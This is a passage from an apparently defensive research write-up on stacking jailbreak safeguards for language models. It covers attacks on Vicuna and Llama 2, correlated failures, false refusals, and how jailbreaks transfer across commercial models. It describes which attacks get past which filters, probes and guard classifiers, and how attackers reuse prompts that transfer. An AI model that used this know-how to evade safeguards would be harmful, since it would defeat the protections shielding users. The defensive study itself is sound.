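|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe of a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over four altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
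| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All seven together | 2% | not tested | 83% |

The probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal state, and the vote is a version of SmoothLLM. The guard is a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge prompts and answers. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference to the genetic attack.

The researchers distinguish three questions that people often confuse:

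- Do the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each?
- Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

Only the second matches the formula for joint failure.

### The same requests

To test whether safeguards fail on the same requests, the researchers attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. Some requests get through more easily than others whatever the safeguard, so the comparison needed a baseline. The researchers ran the genetic attack three times on the model with no safeguards and found an average correlation of 0.620 between runs. The correlation between two safeguards would have to be clearly above 0.620 to be evidence of a shared weakness.

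The experiment can't show that any pair of safeguards shares more failures than two attacks on an unprotected model do. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above the unprotected model's baseline, by at most 0.026, but the three estimates of that baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. This result doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently.

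Differences in difficulty between requests can produce correlations this large. Suppose two defenses each fail on 90% of attempts at easy requests and 10% at hard ones, and their failures are otherwise independent. If half of the requests are easy, each defense fails 50% of the time and both fail 41% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.64. In the experiment, controlling for how easily each request broke the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs.

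The cause of the correlation matters when replacing one of two safeguards. If the correlation comes from easy requests, switching to a safeguard that works differently may not reduce it. The cause doesn't affect how many attacks get through the safeguards already running.

The six pairs with the guard had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values don't necessarily mean that the safeguards fail on different inputs. When one defense fails 3% of the time and another fails 72% of the time, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if every request that beats the guard also beats the other safeguard.

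### The same prompt and the whole stack

For the second question, the researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to nearly all the prompts. An evaluator can't learn how such safeguards work from the correlation between them, and so should always include the unprotected model in the comparison.

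The share of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a misleading measure of how well it works. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Yet the successful attacks were almost the same as with no safeguard, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Answering the third question requires an attack on the whole stack. With the guard removed, the genetic attack got 57.3% of requests past the other six layers. Testing those layers one at a time had suggested 47.3%, the share of requests that got past every layer. The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between layers.

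Chance in the attack probably explains much of the gap between the predicted and measured success rates. If two attack runs on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, and their results have a correlation of 0.62, both runs will succeed on only about 67% of requests. Treating those runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore predict a 67% success rate for a model with no protection, when the true rate is 74%. The gaps for pairs of safeguards were about this size. For the two probes, the rate predicted from separate tests was 67% and the measured rate was 75%. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

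Interactions between safeguards are a much better explanation for the false refusals. At least one safeguard refused 60% of the harmless requests on its own, but the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a separate set, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly.

The guard alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the first set of harmless requests. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the share of attacks let through to 2.3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and more than tripled the false refusals.

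### A different attack and a different model

The guard did much worse against the rewriting attack, letting through 19% of attempts, even though this attack tried only about 24 prompts per request and the genetic attack tried about 720. The genetic attack's recombined role-play sentences look like a jailbreak to a classifier, but a reworded request can look harmless. The rewriting attack succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard helped little. This comparison is slightly unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts the attacker had already tuned on the unprotected model.

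On Vicuna, prompts tuned against the vote over altered copies succeeded 60% of the time with the vote and 74% without it. On Llama 2, such prompts succeeded more often with the vote (53%) than without it (42%). The Llama 2 result would fit the evidence that noise can weaken a refusal, but it comes from a single run, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (p = 0.09).

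Without a safeguard, the genetic attack broke only about 15% of requests on Llama 2, too few to estimate the baseline reliably. Difficulty explained 34% of the average correlation there, about half as much as on Vicuna.

Both models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current commercial system would perform. The study also left out multi-turn attacks and prompt injection. Its method works only on safeguards that fail fairly often, because one that almost never fails produces too few failures to correlate. Labeling errors had a limited effect. After a person relabeled the disputed cases, the baseline moved to 0.594 and no pair without the guard was above it. The experiment does show that very different mechanisms can all miss the same attack, and that a safeguard's results against one attack may not hold for another.

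### Mistakes that language models share

Other researchers have compared models from different developers, mostly on exam questions and forecasts instead of jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This may be partly because the questions that good models get wrong tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer.

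Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five judges were already equivalent to about two, and at this correlation a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member got 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

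Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The panel would probably be right more often on clearer questions.

If every model in a group is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so a perfect method of choosing would score 94.8%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models had put the share of problems that all of them would fail at only about 2.3%. When the models were about equally good, combining answers from different models still worked better than combining repeated answers from a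 single model.

Using models from different developers seems to help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open models, using probes of their internal states to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because about half of the shared errors came from the term p₁p₂ in the formula for joint failure. That term depends on how accurate the models are, not on how different they are.

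Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these results directly measures whether models comply with the same harmful requests, but they make independent failures a poor default assumption. This also applies to methods such as Consensus Sampling, which needs enough of its models to be safe on the given prompt.

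### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Attack transfer is more relevant to a defender. A jailbreak transfers if an attacker tunes it on one model and it works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early results in which GCG prompts tuned on two open models worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. The paper also explores using transfer for defense, by checking how a small model responds to a prompt before the main model sees it.

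In more recent tests, attacks tuned on one model often work on others, but far from reliably. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks tuned on Qwen2.5 14B and then sent unchanged to other developers' models.

| Target | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 9B | 43.9% |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found an average transfer rate of about 43% for the attack that transferred best. Rates can be much higher for attacks that exploit a weakness common to many models, and *ICON* (2026) reports 68% to 96% for one such method.

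The similarity of the models also matters. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all 380 pairings of 20 open models, using a fixed set of jailbreaks. The more alike two models were internally, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. A defender can therefore use similarity to rule out some bad pairings, but a dissimilar pair may still be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

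If a service requires two models to agree before it answers, a transfer rate of 30% means the second model would stop 70% of the prompts that beat the first. An attacker can discard those and use the rest. Transfer rates probably also understate the risk from prompts tuned against both models at once, as they did for random mixtures of image classifiers.

### When another member is worth its cost

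Adding another model or safeguard helps only if it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter misses 20% of the attacks. The service adds a second filter that also misses 20%. It now blocks any request that either filter flags, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests.

| Correlation between missed attacks | Extra attacks stopped | Extra false refusals per attack stopped |
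|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | up to 125 |
| 0.6 | 64 | up to 312 |

The second filter could add about 20,000 false refusals in either case, or fewer if both filters flag the same harmless requests. Accepting 312 false refusals to stop one attack might be reasonable if the attacker wants help with a biological weapon, but probably not if the attacker wants copyrighted song lyrics.

An added defense's effect on harmless requests also matters. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 defenses on small models that read both text and images. Some, such as safety reminders, mostly made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Others, such as rewriting the request, made it better at telling the two apart. Combining two defenses of the first kind improved safety but caused more false refusals, while combining one of each kind gave a better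 balance.

In a majority vote, a new member should be about as accurate as the existing ones, since weaker judges can outvote the best one. A weak member can be more useful in a stack where any layer can block a request, if it catches something the others miss and rarely refuses harmless requests. The defender can check whether it does both by attacking the stack with and without the new layer, using more than one kind of attack, and counting false refusals both times.

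The same money might also buy a better single defense. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% of attacks get past both. A single filter that missed 10% would let fewer through and add only one set of false refusals.
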